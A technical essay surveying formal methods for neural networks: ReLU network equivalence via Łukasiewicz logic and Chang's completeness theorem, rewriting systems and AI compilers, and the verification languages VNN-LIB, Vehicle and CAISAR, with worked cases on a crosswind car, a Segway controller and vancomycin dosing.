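They tried three types of network, each with 30 different sets of random weights. One type was based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, and another processed its input one symbol at a time. With vectors of 64 numbers, the search succeeded every time, in some cases after only 1,000 of the permitted 20,000 training iterations. This supports a 2024 conjecture by Schuurmans and colleagues, which they themselves called extreme, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly already a universal computer.

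Lewandowski and colleagues infer that training does not give a model its computational power but makes it easier to program, because people can then write the instructions in ordinary language. The experiment with the random network also allows a more modest interpretation. That network had no information about the rules, so all of it had to come from the codebook. A codebook for 249 symbols and a stop symbol, with 64 numbers each, contains 16,000 numbers, which the researchers had fitted to just 1,857 rules. In the experiment with Llama 4, the system prompt contained the rules. Both experiments show that universality requires only that a network can be made to reproduce a table of 1,857 entries, since the surrounding program supplies the memory and the repetition.

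They also argue that an inherent computational limit cannot explain a language model's failures at planning or mathematics, because some prompt would produce the right behaviour. This is true in the sense that any laptop could prove a theorem if somebody wrote the right program. But the argument does not show how to find the prompt, and a computation that needs 980,400 calls to move one cell to the right is impractical.

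### What the test establishes

This verification result is unusually strong because the specification is complete and separate from the model, and the researchers checked the model on every input the specification covers. The test therefore amounts to a proof by cases, and it did not require understanding any of the model's weights.

The proof holds for one model with one system prompt, at temperature zero and with fixed seeds. Changing a word of the prompt creates 1,857 new contexts to test. The result also does not cover other inputs, even very similar ones. The 249 symbols can form 62,001 pairs, and the rules apply to only 3% of them. It is unknown how Llama 4 would reply to the other pairs, or whether it would answer a medical question correctly.

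Rounding differences could also change a reply, even with fixed seeds and temperature zero. Even very rare errors matter over a long computation. At one error per million calls, a single move to the right on a string of 100 symbols would more likely than not contain an error.

An engineer could use such a test for a component of a larger system if another program passes the component only inputs from the tested list. But anyone with a complete list of inputs and correct outputs can store it in a lookup table, which is faster and makes no rounding errors.

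## Equations that transform one ReLU network into another

Researchers could test Llama 4 on all 1,857 contexts because the list was finite. A ReLU network takes real numbers as inputs, so nobody can list them all to find out whether two networks always agree. Instead, one can look for equations that transform one network into the other. Take these two:

- ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x))
- ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

The first has two hidden layers (layers of neurons between the input and the output), because it applies ρ to the result of another ρ. The second has one hidden layer with two neurons. They still agree at each of these points:

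| x | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | ρ(1 − 3) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0.3 | ρ(1 − 0.7) = 0.3 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |
| 1 | ρ(1 − 0) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 3 | ρ(1 − 0) = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The two networks also agree everywhere else. In the first, 1 − ρ(1 − x) is the smaller of x and 1, and the outer ρ turns negative values into 0. In the second, ρ(x) also turns negative values into 0, and subtracting ρ(x − 1) removes any excess over 1.

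Reordering the neurons in a layer does not change a network's function. Neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, since ρ(2x) = 2ρ(x). The identity ρ(t) − ρ(−t) = t also allows one neuron to be replaced with several in the same layer. But none of these changes alters the number of hidden layers, so they cannot turn the first network into the second. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) uses this pair to show that ReLU networks need equations that span several layers. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2021) proved that networks that use tanh instead of ρ do not need such equations.

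### Łukasiewicz logic

Zhang and Bölcskei take the missing equations from Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. It has three operations:

- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- ¬x = 1 − x

For example, 0.7 ⊕ 0.6 = 1 and 0.7 ⊙ 0.6 = 0.3. If the only values are 0 and 1, the operations are the ordinary "or", "and" and "not". Some laws of ordinary logic fail for other values, such as the law that "x or x" equals x, since 0.3 ⊕ 0.3 = 0.6.

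Each operation is a small ReLU network, because x ⊙ y = ρ(x + y − 1) and x ⊕ y = 1 − ρ(1 − x − y), while ¬x needs no neuron. Every formula therefore translates into a network with integer weights. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function that takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number in the same range is the truth function of some formula exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly these functions, as long as their outputs stay between 0 and 1.

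Six axioms are enough for this logic, with 1 as an abbreviation for ¬0 and x ⊙ y for ¬(¬x ⊕ ¬y):

1. x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x
2. (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z)
3. x ⊕ 0 = x
4. x ⊕ 1 = 1
5. ¬¬x = x
6. (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x

Each side of the sixth equation is the larger of x and y, because x ⊙ ¬y equals ρ(x − y).

C. C. Chang proved in the late 1950s that the axioms are complete, meaning that if two formulas have the same value for all inputs between 0 and 1, applying the axioms finitely many times turns one into the other. The two equations for addition in the first section are incomplete, because they do not imply x + 0 = x, which is true for all ordinary numbers.

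### From a network to a formula

*Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) shows how to extract a formula from a network. One of its examples is g(x) = ρ(2x) − 2ρ(2x − 1), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

1. Replace ρ with σ, which works like ρ but also cuts off values above 1. The input to the first neuron can reach 2, so this neuron becomes two: ρ(2x) = σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1). The input to the other never exceeds 1, so ρ(2x − 1) = σ(2x − 1). This leaves g(x) = σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1).
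2. Write each neuron as a formula. Here σ(2x) is x ⊕ x and σ(2x − 1) is x ⊙ x. The output, which subtracts one value v from another value u, is u ⊙ ¬v.
3. Substitute the first two formulas into the third. The result is (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

At x = 0.8 this formula gives 1 ⊙ ¬0.6 = 0.4, and g(0.8) is indeed 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

For a neuron σ(f) with larger weights, the second step relies on the identity

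σ(f) = (σ(f − x₁) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ σ(f − x₁ + 1)

This reduces the weight of x₁ by one. If the weight is negative, the identity σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f) first changes its sign. Each reduction lowers the sum of the absolute weights, so the procedure terminates. But each reduction also replaces one σ with two, so the formula for a neuron whose absolute weights add up to m can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables.

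The same function can have a short or a very long formula, depending on the network that computes it. Applying g five times in a row gives a zigzag with 32 linear pieces. A deep network that repeats g yields a formula with exactly 4⁵ = 1,024 variable occurrences. A network that computes the same zigzag with a single hidden layer yields a formula whose length is on the order of 2⁶⁴.

Trained weights are seldom integers. For fractions, Zhang and Bölcskei add operations that divide by a whole number, and for real weights they add an operation Δᵣ that multiplies by r, for each number r from 0 to 1. For the neuron ρ(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) from the first section, with inputs between 0 and 1, the method for fractions multiplies everything by 100 and splits the neuron into pieces with weights 33 and 20. The longest resulting formula has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ variable occurrences, whereas the method for real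 numbers gives Δ₀.₃₃x₁ ⊕ Δ₀.₂x₂.

Zhang and Bölcskei hope that such formulas will provide a logical description of the data on which a network was trained. The short formula above does not do this, because it just restates weights such as 0.33 in another notation. Their experiments don't test the idea either, because they extracted formulas from networks built from random formulas rather than trained on data. When the original formula had 4 to 14 variable occurrences, the one extracted from the deep network was almost the same length. This shows that extraction preserves structure built into a network, but training may not produce such structure.

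### From one network to another

The 2026 theorem concerns ReLU networks with integer weights that take inputs from the unit cube (every input lies between 0 and 1) and return a number between 0 and 1. If two such networks are non-degenerate (defined below), they compute the same function on the cube exactly when the axioms can transform one network's formula into the other's. The proof takes only a few lines, given extraction and Chang's theorem. Converting formulas back into networks is harder.

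A single formula does not contain enough information for this. The networks ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1) and ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2) have different numbers of neurons, but both become a product of six x's, and only the brackets differ. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore stop before the last substitution and keep a graph with the network's layers and a formula at each node. Three operations suffice for any derivation on these graphs: rewriting a node's formula with an axiom, collapsing a layer by substituting its formulas into the next, and the reverse, expanding a formula into two layers.

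For example, ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂) and ρ(x₂ − x₁) + ρ(x₁) both compute the larger of two inputs. Collapsing the hidden layer of the first network gives a single node with the formula (x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂) ⊕ x₂. Axiom 6 turns this into (x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₁, and expanding this new formula gives the second network, apart from small changes in how its formulas are written. The intermediate graphs are not ReLU networks, because no single neuron can compute the larger of two numbers.

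The last step, construction, recovers the weights and biases from the formulas at the nodes. Extracting the graph of a non-degenerate network and immediately applying construction gives back exactly the original network. Different non-degenerate networks therefore have different graphs.

Derivations can also make a network smaller. One of Zhang and Bölcskei's examples has the formula

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))

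The second half contains both x and ¬x. Reordering it brings them together, and x ⊙ ¬x = 0, so the half equals 0. Only x ⊙ y remains, which needs one neuron. Any property already proved of the larger network's outputs also holds for the smaller network's outputs, provided the arithmetic is exact.

### What the theorem leaves out

A network is non-degenerate if every hidden neuron is positive for some inputs and zero for others, no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of that layer's inputs, and every hidden neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight. If a network violates one of these conditions, we can remove one of its neurons, merge it with another or absorb it into a neighbouring layer.

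The two networks at the start of this section show that the condition depends on the range of inputs. Between 0 and 1, ρ(x − 1) is always zero, so the second network is degenerate and the theorem does not apply. Both networks simply return x there. On the range from −1 to 2, every neuron is sometimes positive and sometimes zero. Substituting x = 3t − 1 maps this range to t between 0 and 1 and keeps the weights whole:

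- ρ(1 − ρ(2 − 3t))
- ρ(3t − 1) − ρ(3t − 2)

Let A be the formula for σ(3t), which is t ⊕ t ⊕ t, and B the formula for σ(3t − 1), which is ((t ⊙ t) ⊕ t) ⊙ (t ⊕ t). After a few simplifications, the first network becomes A ⊙ B and the second becomes B. The two are equal because B is above 0 only when A is 1. This argument uses the formulas' values, not the axioms. Chang's theorem guarantees that the axioms also lead from A ⊙ B to B, but it does not provide the derivation.

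Zhang and Bölcskei extend the theorem to fractional and real weights, using the additional operations and axioms for them. With real weights, rescaling also makes the theorem apply to any box of inputs and any range of outputs. A further version covers integer-weight networks whose inputs are all multiples of 1/k, for which more equations hold. For example, when k = 1, the only inputs are 0 and 1, so x ⊕ x = x is true again.

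All versions assume exact arithmetic. If x is 10²⁰, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds x − 1 to x. The network ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) then returns 0, while ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) correctly returns 1. Replacing one network with an equivalent one can therefore change the output of a deployed system.

### Is there a convergent set of rules?

With a convergent set of rewrite rules for Łukasiewicz logic, a program could reduce the formulas of two networks to normal form and compare the results. The axioms do not supply such rules directly. Axiom 1, the commutative law, does not work as a rewrite rule in either direction, though a system like Maude can build it and the associative law into matching. Axiom 6 has the same problem, because exchanging x and y turns its left side into its right side, but building those two laws into matching does not solve it.

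Zhang and Bölcskei use the term "normal form" differently, calling a graph normal if the formula at each node comes from a single neuron. Many normal graphs can represent the same function, so comparing two of them does not settle whether the networks are equivalent. They write that a terminating and confluent set of rules is missing. Canonical formulas exist, but the known methods compute them from the function's linear pieces and do not produce a sequence of axiom applications.

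A program could still list all derivations from the first formula until the second appears. This will eventually succeed if the two networks are equivalent, although it could take longer than a human lifetime, but the program will run forever if they are not.

Other algorithms can always decide whether two formulas are equal, but no known one is fast in every case. Mundici showed in *Satisfiability in many-valued sentential logic is NP-complete* (1987) that deciding whether a formula can take the value 1 is as hard as the same problem in ordinary logic. Deciding whether a formula always has the value 1 is coNP-complete, and so is deciding whether two formulas u and v are equal. This is because (u ⊙ ¬v) ⊕ (v ⊙ ¬u) equals the distance between u and v, so the formulas are equal exactly when the negation of this expression always has the value 1.

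One input on which two formulas differ is enough to prove that they are not equal, but proving that they are equal may take much longer. Unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, the length of the shortest derivation for some equal formulas grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the formulas. Even a convergent set of rules could not always reach the normal form in polynomial time unless P = NP.

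### Boolean algebra and lattices

Zhang and Bölcskei contrast their open problem with Boolean logic, where they say convergent rules bring every formula to a standard form. However, Socher-Ambrosius proves in *Boolean Algebra Admits No Convergent Term Rewriting System* that no convergent rules for Boolean algebra exist if they use only "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), even with the commutative and associative laws built into matching.

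Building in the distributive laws as well does not help. The term x ∨ (y ∧ z) would then count as the same term as (x ∧ x) ∨ (x ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ x) ∨ (y ∧ z). Any convergent system for Boolean algebra must simplify x ∧ x to x and x ∨ (x ∧ z) to x. These steps lead back to x ∨ (y ∧ z), so the rewriting could go on forever.

A convergent system does exist if we add symbols, as Jieh Hsiang did in 1985. His system uses + for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. It rewrites ¬x as x + 1 and x ∨ y as xy + x + y, where xy means "x and y". The formulas ¬(x ∨ y) and ¬x ∧ ¬y then both become xy + x + y + 1. Whether convergent rules exist can therefore depend on the choice of symbols as well as the theory.

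Lattices are a more general kind of structure, with two operations that behave in some ways like "smaller of" and "larger of". *Term rewrite systems for lattice theory* (Freese, Nation and Ježek, 1994) shows that lattices have no finite convergent system, again with commutativity and associativity built in. RTALooP's *Problem #77* (1993), an entry in a list of open problems in rewriting, calls this somewhat surprising. Every lattice term has a shortest equivalent, unique except for order and brackets, but no finite set of rules can rewrite every term to its shortest form.

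Nobody has found a convergent system for Łukasiewicz logic or proved that there is none. Its formulas can express "smaller of" and "larger of", but the lack of a convergent system for lattices doesn't rule one out here, because Łukasiewicz logic has more operations than a lattice and satisfies more equations. Extra symbols can help, as Hsiang's system shows. Extra equations can too, since some narrower classes of lattices do have a convergent system, according to Math. Reviews' *Review of Free Lattice*.

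*Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra* (Boisseau and Piedeleu, 2021) gives another complete set of equations for piecewise-linear systems, using diagrams of components joined by wires instead of formulas. The equations cover relations as well as functions, so they can describe an ideal diode, where neither current nor voltage is the input. Here too, completeness guarantees only that a derivation exists, and Boisseau and Piedeleu concede that working with large diagrams can be prohibitive.

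### How AI compilers rewrite networks

Compilers for AI models routinely rewrite networks without a complete set of equations. A compiler represents a model as a graph of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and replaces parts of the graph with faster or more detailed versions. It does not have to decide whether two networks are equivalent, so it can use a few rules that only simplify. For Łukasiewicz formulas, these could be x ⊕ 0 → x, x ⊕ 1 → 1, ¬¬x → x, ¬0 → 1 and ¬1 → 0. These rules are convergent, because each one shortens the formula and, where two rules overlap, applying either first leads to the same result (¬¬0, for instance, always becomes 0). But they cannot prove even simple equations such as x ⊕ ¬x = 1.

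Real compilers have far more rules, usually with no proof that the rules are convergent. Absar compares the two main ways to apply rules in the MLIR toolkit. One is the greedy driver, the program with an iteration limit described in the section on termination. It never undoes a step and does not guarantee confluence, so the order of the rules can affect the final program.

The other mechanism, dialect conversion, translates operations from one level of detail to another, for example from general arithmetic to instructions closer to the machine. The programmer marks the old operations as illegal, and the compiler must replace all of them or restore the original program. Absar argues that this always terminates, because no rule may turn a new operation back into an old one. Dialect conversion does not guarantee confluence, so the result may depend on the order in which the compiler applies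 the rules. The order cannot matter if each old operation has only one replacement, but when there are several, the framework picks one, so the designer must make sure they are all acceptable.

Absar gives the rules a → b, b → a and b → c as an example of a system that is not confluent, but the system is confluent. The section on termination used the same rules to show that rewriting can go on forever. Absar argues that one computation can reach c while another alternates between a and b, so the two never meet. Confluence requires only that they *can* meet, and c can always be reached from a or b. A compiler with these rules can never arrive at two different normal forms, but it may hit its limit and return a or b. Fixing this requires a better order of steps or a rule set without the cycle, and adding rules to join critical pairs would not help.

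Some compilers avoid choosing an order for the rewrite rules by using e-graphs, data structures that store many equivalent versions of a program. The compiler adds new versions without deleting old ones and picks the most efficient one at the end. If it can add every version the rules allow, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. But the number of versions can grow exponentially, so the compiler often has to stop early, and then the order can matter.

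Confluent rules can still be wrong, so each rule must also preserve what the program computes. Even regrouping a sum can change the result because of rounding, especially with the low-precision numbers common in AI, so MLIR has a setting that programmers use to explicitly permit regrouping. MLIR automatically checks types and some other structural requirements, but it relies on the C++ code of its rules and on tests for assurance that a rewritten program still computes the right function. It does not produce a proof that another program could check.

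## Logical languages for stating what a network should compute

An equivalence proof can show that two networks give the same outputs, but both may be wrong. Stating what a network should compute requires a language for conditions on its inputs and outputs. A common choice is linear real arithmetic, whose variables stand for real numbers. Its terms are sums such as 0.5x + 2y − 3, in which fixed numbers multiply the variables. Its formulas compare terms using ≤ and combine comparisons with "not", "or" and "there is an x such that". Other symbols, including <, =, ∧ ("and"), ⇒ ("implies") and ∀ ("for all"), abbreviate formulas built from these. The language has no products of two variables and no exponentials.

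Bollig adds one kind of formula, N(x) = y, which is true if the network N returns y on the input x. The network with the unfriendly weights from the first section can serve as an example:

N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24 · ρ(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 · ρ(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 · ρ(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

### Bounds, robustness and monotonicity

The simplest properties bound the output over a region of inputs:

∀x₁, x₂, y: (0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5 ∧ N(x₁, x₂) = y) ⇒ y ≤ 5.5

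This formula is true. The coefficients of the three ρ's are positive, so N is convex and reaches its maximum over a square at a corner. Its values at the four corners are about 0.07, 5.46, 5.06 and 5.03.

Local robustness concerns a classifier, which returns a score for each class and chooses the highest. Let v be a particular image with k pixels, and let c be the class that the network assigns to it. The network is robust around v if no change of at most ε per pixel alters the class:

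∀x, y: (|x₁ − v₁| ≤ ε ∧ … ∧ |xₖ − vₖ| ≤ ε ∧ N(x) = y) ⇒ y_c > y_j for every other class j

Each absolute value stands for two linear comparisons, v₁ − ε ≤ x₁ and x₁ ≤ v₁ + ε. The formula covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to v.

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A bank might require this of a credit score and an applicant's income. For N and its first input, with all inputs between 0 and 5, the formula is:

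∀x₁, x₁′, x₂, y, y′: (x₁ ≤ x₁′ ∧ N(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ N(x₁′, x₂) = y′) ⇒ y ≤ y′

N appears twice in this formula because monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, and a single run cannot violate it. The formula is false for this network, since N(0, 5) = 5.056 but N(5, 5) = 5.032. Properties that compare runs are called hyperproperties. Bollig's formula for fairness also compares two runs. It requires the network to reach the same decision for any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender.

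For ReLU networks, one can replace N(x) = y with ordinary linear arithmetic. A neuron y = ρ(z) becomes

(z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z)

where ∨ means "or". Bollig shows that this translation takes polynomial time and that an algorithm can decide whether any formula of linear real arithmetic is true. In principle, the algorithm therefore settles all three kinds of property for any ReLU network. Some properties need very long formulas, however. To state that the order of the inputs does not matter, Bollig writes one condition for each possible order, which for ten inputs means 3,628,800 conditions.

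### VNN-LIB

Most verifiers accept a more limited language called VNN-LIB, the standard format of the field's annual competition. A VNN-LIB file contains constraints on numbered inputs and outputs, and a separate ONNX file contains the network. The verifier searches for values that satisfy all the constraints, so the user has to write the negation of the desired property, which holds if no such values exist. For the bound above, the constraints are 0 ≤ X₀ ≤ 5, 0 ≤ X₁ ≤ 5 and Y₀ ≥ 5.5.

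Cordeiro and colleagues list several faults in the first version. A file can refer to only one network, and hyperproperties such as monotonicity need special tools. Since every pixel needs its own constraints, the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image. The language also has no formal semantics, meaning a mathematical definition of its constraints. ONNX has no formal semantics either, and its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a formula.

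*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that allows several networks in one query, gives access to hidden layers and has a formal semantics. To define the semantics without waiting for ONNX, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) introduces "network theories", which define the meaning of a network format separately. A query therefore has a precise meaning once the network's operations have been precisely defined.

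### Between the requirement and the running program

Even a precise query may not express what its author meant. Cordeiro and colleagues describe where the meaning can change between a person's intention and the running program.

An image classifier should work on the images it receives in use, but nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, so specifications usually use small regions around the images in a data set instead.

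The next change happens between the specification and the verifier's query. Engineers think in degrees, kilograms and yes-or-no answers, while a network receives a list of rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. For example, if 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the usual query allows every value from 0 to 1, so a verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither answer. Restricting the query to 0 or 1 avoids this, but each such either-or choice greatly increases the computation that verification needs.

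Finally, the verified network may differ from the one that runs. Rounding is one reason, as the section on confluence explained. Another is that converting a network to ONNX is still largely manual, and nobody proves that the conversion is correct.

To keep these steps under control, Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a whole program into three parts:

1. The network has some property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
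2. Any function with this property, combined with the conversion of units, has a corresponding property in the terms of the problem.
3. Any component with the second property makes the whole program meet its specification.

Only the first part depends on the network's weights. The other two can treat the network as an unknown function, as a proof assistant treats an opaque function.

### Vehicle and a car in a crosswind

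Vehicle (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) is a specification language built around this division. It represents a network only by its type, for example a function from two numbers to one. The specification can include unit conversions, so its author can write "between 36.5 and 40 °C" and leave the rescaling to the compiler. The compiler produces queries for the verifier Marabou and an Agda file in which the network is an opaque function with the specified property.

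Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide. At each step, the crosswind changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network with over 20,000 nodes receives the new reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car must never be more than 3 units from the centre. Marabou has to establish this property:

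if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

Why this suffices takes a little algebra. Suppose the car is at p and was at q one step earlier, with sensor errors e and d. The readings are then x = p + e and y = q + d. The car's last movement, p − q, was the sum of its velocity and the wind. Its next movement is the same sum plus N(x, y) and the change in the wind, w. According to the property, N(x, y) = y − 2x + r, where r is less than 1.25 in size. The next position is therefore

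p + (p − q) + (q + d) − 2(p + e) + r + w = d − 2e + r + w

The positions cancel, and the sum of the remaining terms has absolute value less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the car stays on the road. Its next sensor reading then has absolute value at most 3.25, so the property applies again. Since the car starts in the centre, it follows by induction that it never leaves the road.

Agda checks this argument without using the network's weights. Earlier proofs in Rocq contained the network and handled only networks of 10 or 20 nodes. If engineers retrain the car's network, they have to run Marabou again, but the Agda proof stays the same. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the network is far too large for its task, since the formula y − 2x would be enough to steer the car.

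### CAISAR: moving the specification into the network

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents another high-level specification language. CAISAR can pass properties written in it to nine existing verification tools. One formula can mention several networks, feed the output of one into another, or require the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 on every input. Most of the verifiers accept only one network per query, so CAISAR combines the networks and part of the specification into a single new network.

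Monotonicity shows how this works. Take a network M with inputs x₁, x₁′ and x₂ that runs N twice and subtracts:

M(x₁, x₁′, x₂) = N(x₁′, x₂) − N(x₁, x₂)

N is monotone in its first input if M ≥ 0 whenever x₁ ≤ x₁′. This replaces a comparison of two runs of N with a bound on one run of M, which an ordinary verifier can check. The counterexample above becomes the single input (0, 5, 5), where M = −0.024.

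CAISAR can also build unit conversion into the new network. Alberti and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The first of its standard properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 if another aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower. The original networks use rescaled numbers, in which 1,500 becomes about 3.991. With the conversion inside the network, users can write 1,500.

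The extra operations slow the verifiers down. The verifier PyRAT proved six of ten properties stated in rescaled numbers but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the others. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties stated in the original units, although Marabou had proved the same properties in rescaled numbers. Alberti and colleagues consider these counterexamples wrong and suspect that a difference in numerical precision caused them. Every verifier they tried ran out of time on the comparison of two networks. CAISAR thus lets users state many more properties than current verifiers can prove.

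### RoboChart: replacing a controller with a network

For ACAS Xu, engineers had to invent properties for the network. This is easier if the network replaces a program that already works. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, consider a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They describe its control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots with a formal semantics. One component calculates a correction from the error in the vehicle's angle and the change in that error:

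correction = P · error + D · change

P and D are constants. A ReLU network replaces this component, and the old formula becomes its specification. The network conforms if its output is always within ε of the formula's.

The properties of interest concern the whole control software. For example, Attala and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that, for certain settings of the constants, the original software sets both motor speeds to P times the angle. If the network conforms, the new software does the same within some tolerance. The RoboChart model also describes the network's neurons, as small processes that exchange messages, whereas Vehicle hides the neurons from the proof assistant.

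Attala and colleagues use Marabou to check conformance. They divide the range of each input into intervals and, for each pair of intervals, check that the network's output lies between the formula's lowest value minus ε and its highest value plus ε. This test is weaker than conformance within ε. If P is 10, D is 0 and an interval is 0.1 wide, the formula varies by 1 within the interval, so with ε = 0.05 the network could differ from the formula by almost 1.05 and still pass. Narrower intervals reduce the problem but require more queries. Marabou could also check conformance directly, since the query for the car in the crosswind already relates inputs and outputs in one inequality.

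### Vancomycert: from a medical requirement to a theorem

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) use Vehicle for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. The medical requirement is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit, C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

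To make this precise, they use a standard model that treats the body as a single volume V. It has two more constants, kₐ for how fast the body absorbs the drug and kₑ for how fast it eliminates it. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt))

to the concentration, and the contributions of all doses add up. Each one rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

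Verifiers cannot handle this formula, because it contains exponentials and the treatment has no fixed end. But for a given patient, the height of the peak is just a constant K times the dose. For example, if kₐ is twice kₑ, the two exponentials at the peak are ½ and ¼, and K = 1/(2V). The network f therefore only needs the following property, where c is the concentration just before a dose:

if 0 ≤ c ≤ C_safe, then c + K · f(c) ≤ C_safe

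This is linear, so Marabou can check it. The network also receives the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and the property has to hold for all combinations within these ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and chooses a dose every 12 hours. Sirman and colleagues proved a theorem in Rocq about the whole treatment. It assumes that the time between doses is at least the time to the peak, so the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling when a new dose is due. The new dose adds at most K · f(c) to a concentration that starts at c and would otherwise only fall, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose. By induction, this holds for any number of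 doses.

The property needed two changes before Marabou could accept it. K contains exponentials that a computer cannot represent exactly, so the specification uses upper and lower bounds for them, and Rocq has to check the bounds. Which exponential needs the upper bound depends on whether kₐ or kₑ is larger. The paper's explanation swaps the signs for the two cases, but the formal specification has them right.

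Sirman and colleagues also changed ≤ to <, because Marabou cannot search for violations of ≤. At c = C_safe, the strict inequality would require a negative dose, so they use it only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they require the dose to be smaller than a tiny number ε and count any such dose as zero. The theorem is then true of the real system only if the equipment also treats doses below ε as zero.

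The theorem also omits any drug already in the patient's blood at the start of treatment from its total, which includes only doses that the network gave. It uses this initial amount only to choose the first dose. The same induction would probably work with the initial amount included, since that amount only declines.

The proof also assumes that the constants kₐ, kₑ and V are correct and stay the same, although elimination depends on the kidneys. It assumes that the network receives the exact concentration, whereas the proof about the car allowed for sensor errors. The model describes a drug taken by mouth, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because very little of it passes from the gut into the blood. Sirman and colleagues call their model simplified and present the work as a demonstration of a method.

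The Rocq proof covers all values of the constants, but Marabou has to check the network again for each patient's values. Rocq takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could make the conclusion false. The property only limits overdoses, so a network that gave every patient a nearly zero dose would satisfy it without curing anyone. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

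### Training on a specification

Differentiable logics turn a specification into a training loss, such as the robustness penalty mentioned in the first section. They give each formula a number in place of "true" or "false", and this number changes gradually with the network's weights. In the logic DL2, zero means true and larger numbers mean worse violations:

- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
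- "A or B" becomes their product.

For the bound on N, the loss at an input (x₁, x₂) is max(N(x₁, x₂) − 5.5, 0). During training, one procedure searches the permitted region for the input with the largest loss, and another adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Vehicle can produce such losses from the same specification that it sends to the verifier. This helps avoid the discrepancies that Cordeiro and colleagues report between the property used in training and the property used in verification.

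There is no perfect translation. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare several logics in Rocq. Three of them measure truth from 0 to 1 and define "and" as follows:

| "A and B" | Value for 0.3 and 0.5 | Does it rise whenever A or B rises? | Is "A and A" equal to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, b) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0 | No | No |
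| a · b | 0.15 | Yes, if neither is 0 | No |

The value of "A and B" should rise whenever either part improves, because otherwise training does not reward improving that part. "A and A" should equal A, because otherwise writing a requirement twice changes its weight. In DL2, it doubles the penalty. The position of brackets should also not matter. No definition of "and" can have all three properties. If one did, "A and (A and B)" would equal "(A and A) and B", which is "A and B". Since the value rises whenever the second part rises, "A and B" would have to equal B. By the same reasoning, it would have to equal A, so any two statements would have the same value. The logic STL drops the requirement that the position of brackets not matter.

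Even with a good translation, a loss of zero during training does not prove the property, because the search may have missed the inputs that violate it. The loss for monotonicity of N is max(N(x₁, x₂) − N(x₁′, x₂), 0), where x₁ ≤ x₁′. Violations occur only where x₁ < x₂. In that region, raising x₁ by 1 adds 0.24 · 0.33 = 0.0792 through the first neuron and subtracts 0.84 · 0.1 = 0.084 through the second, so the output falls by 0.0048. A search that tried only pairs with x₁ ≥ x₂ would find a loss of zero every time, and this loss would not change the weights.

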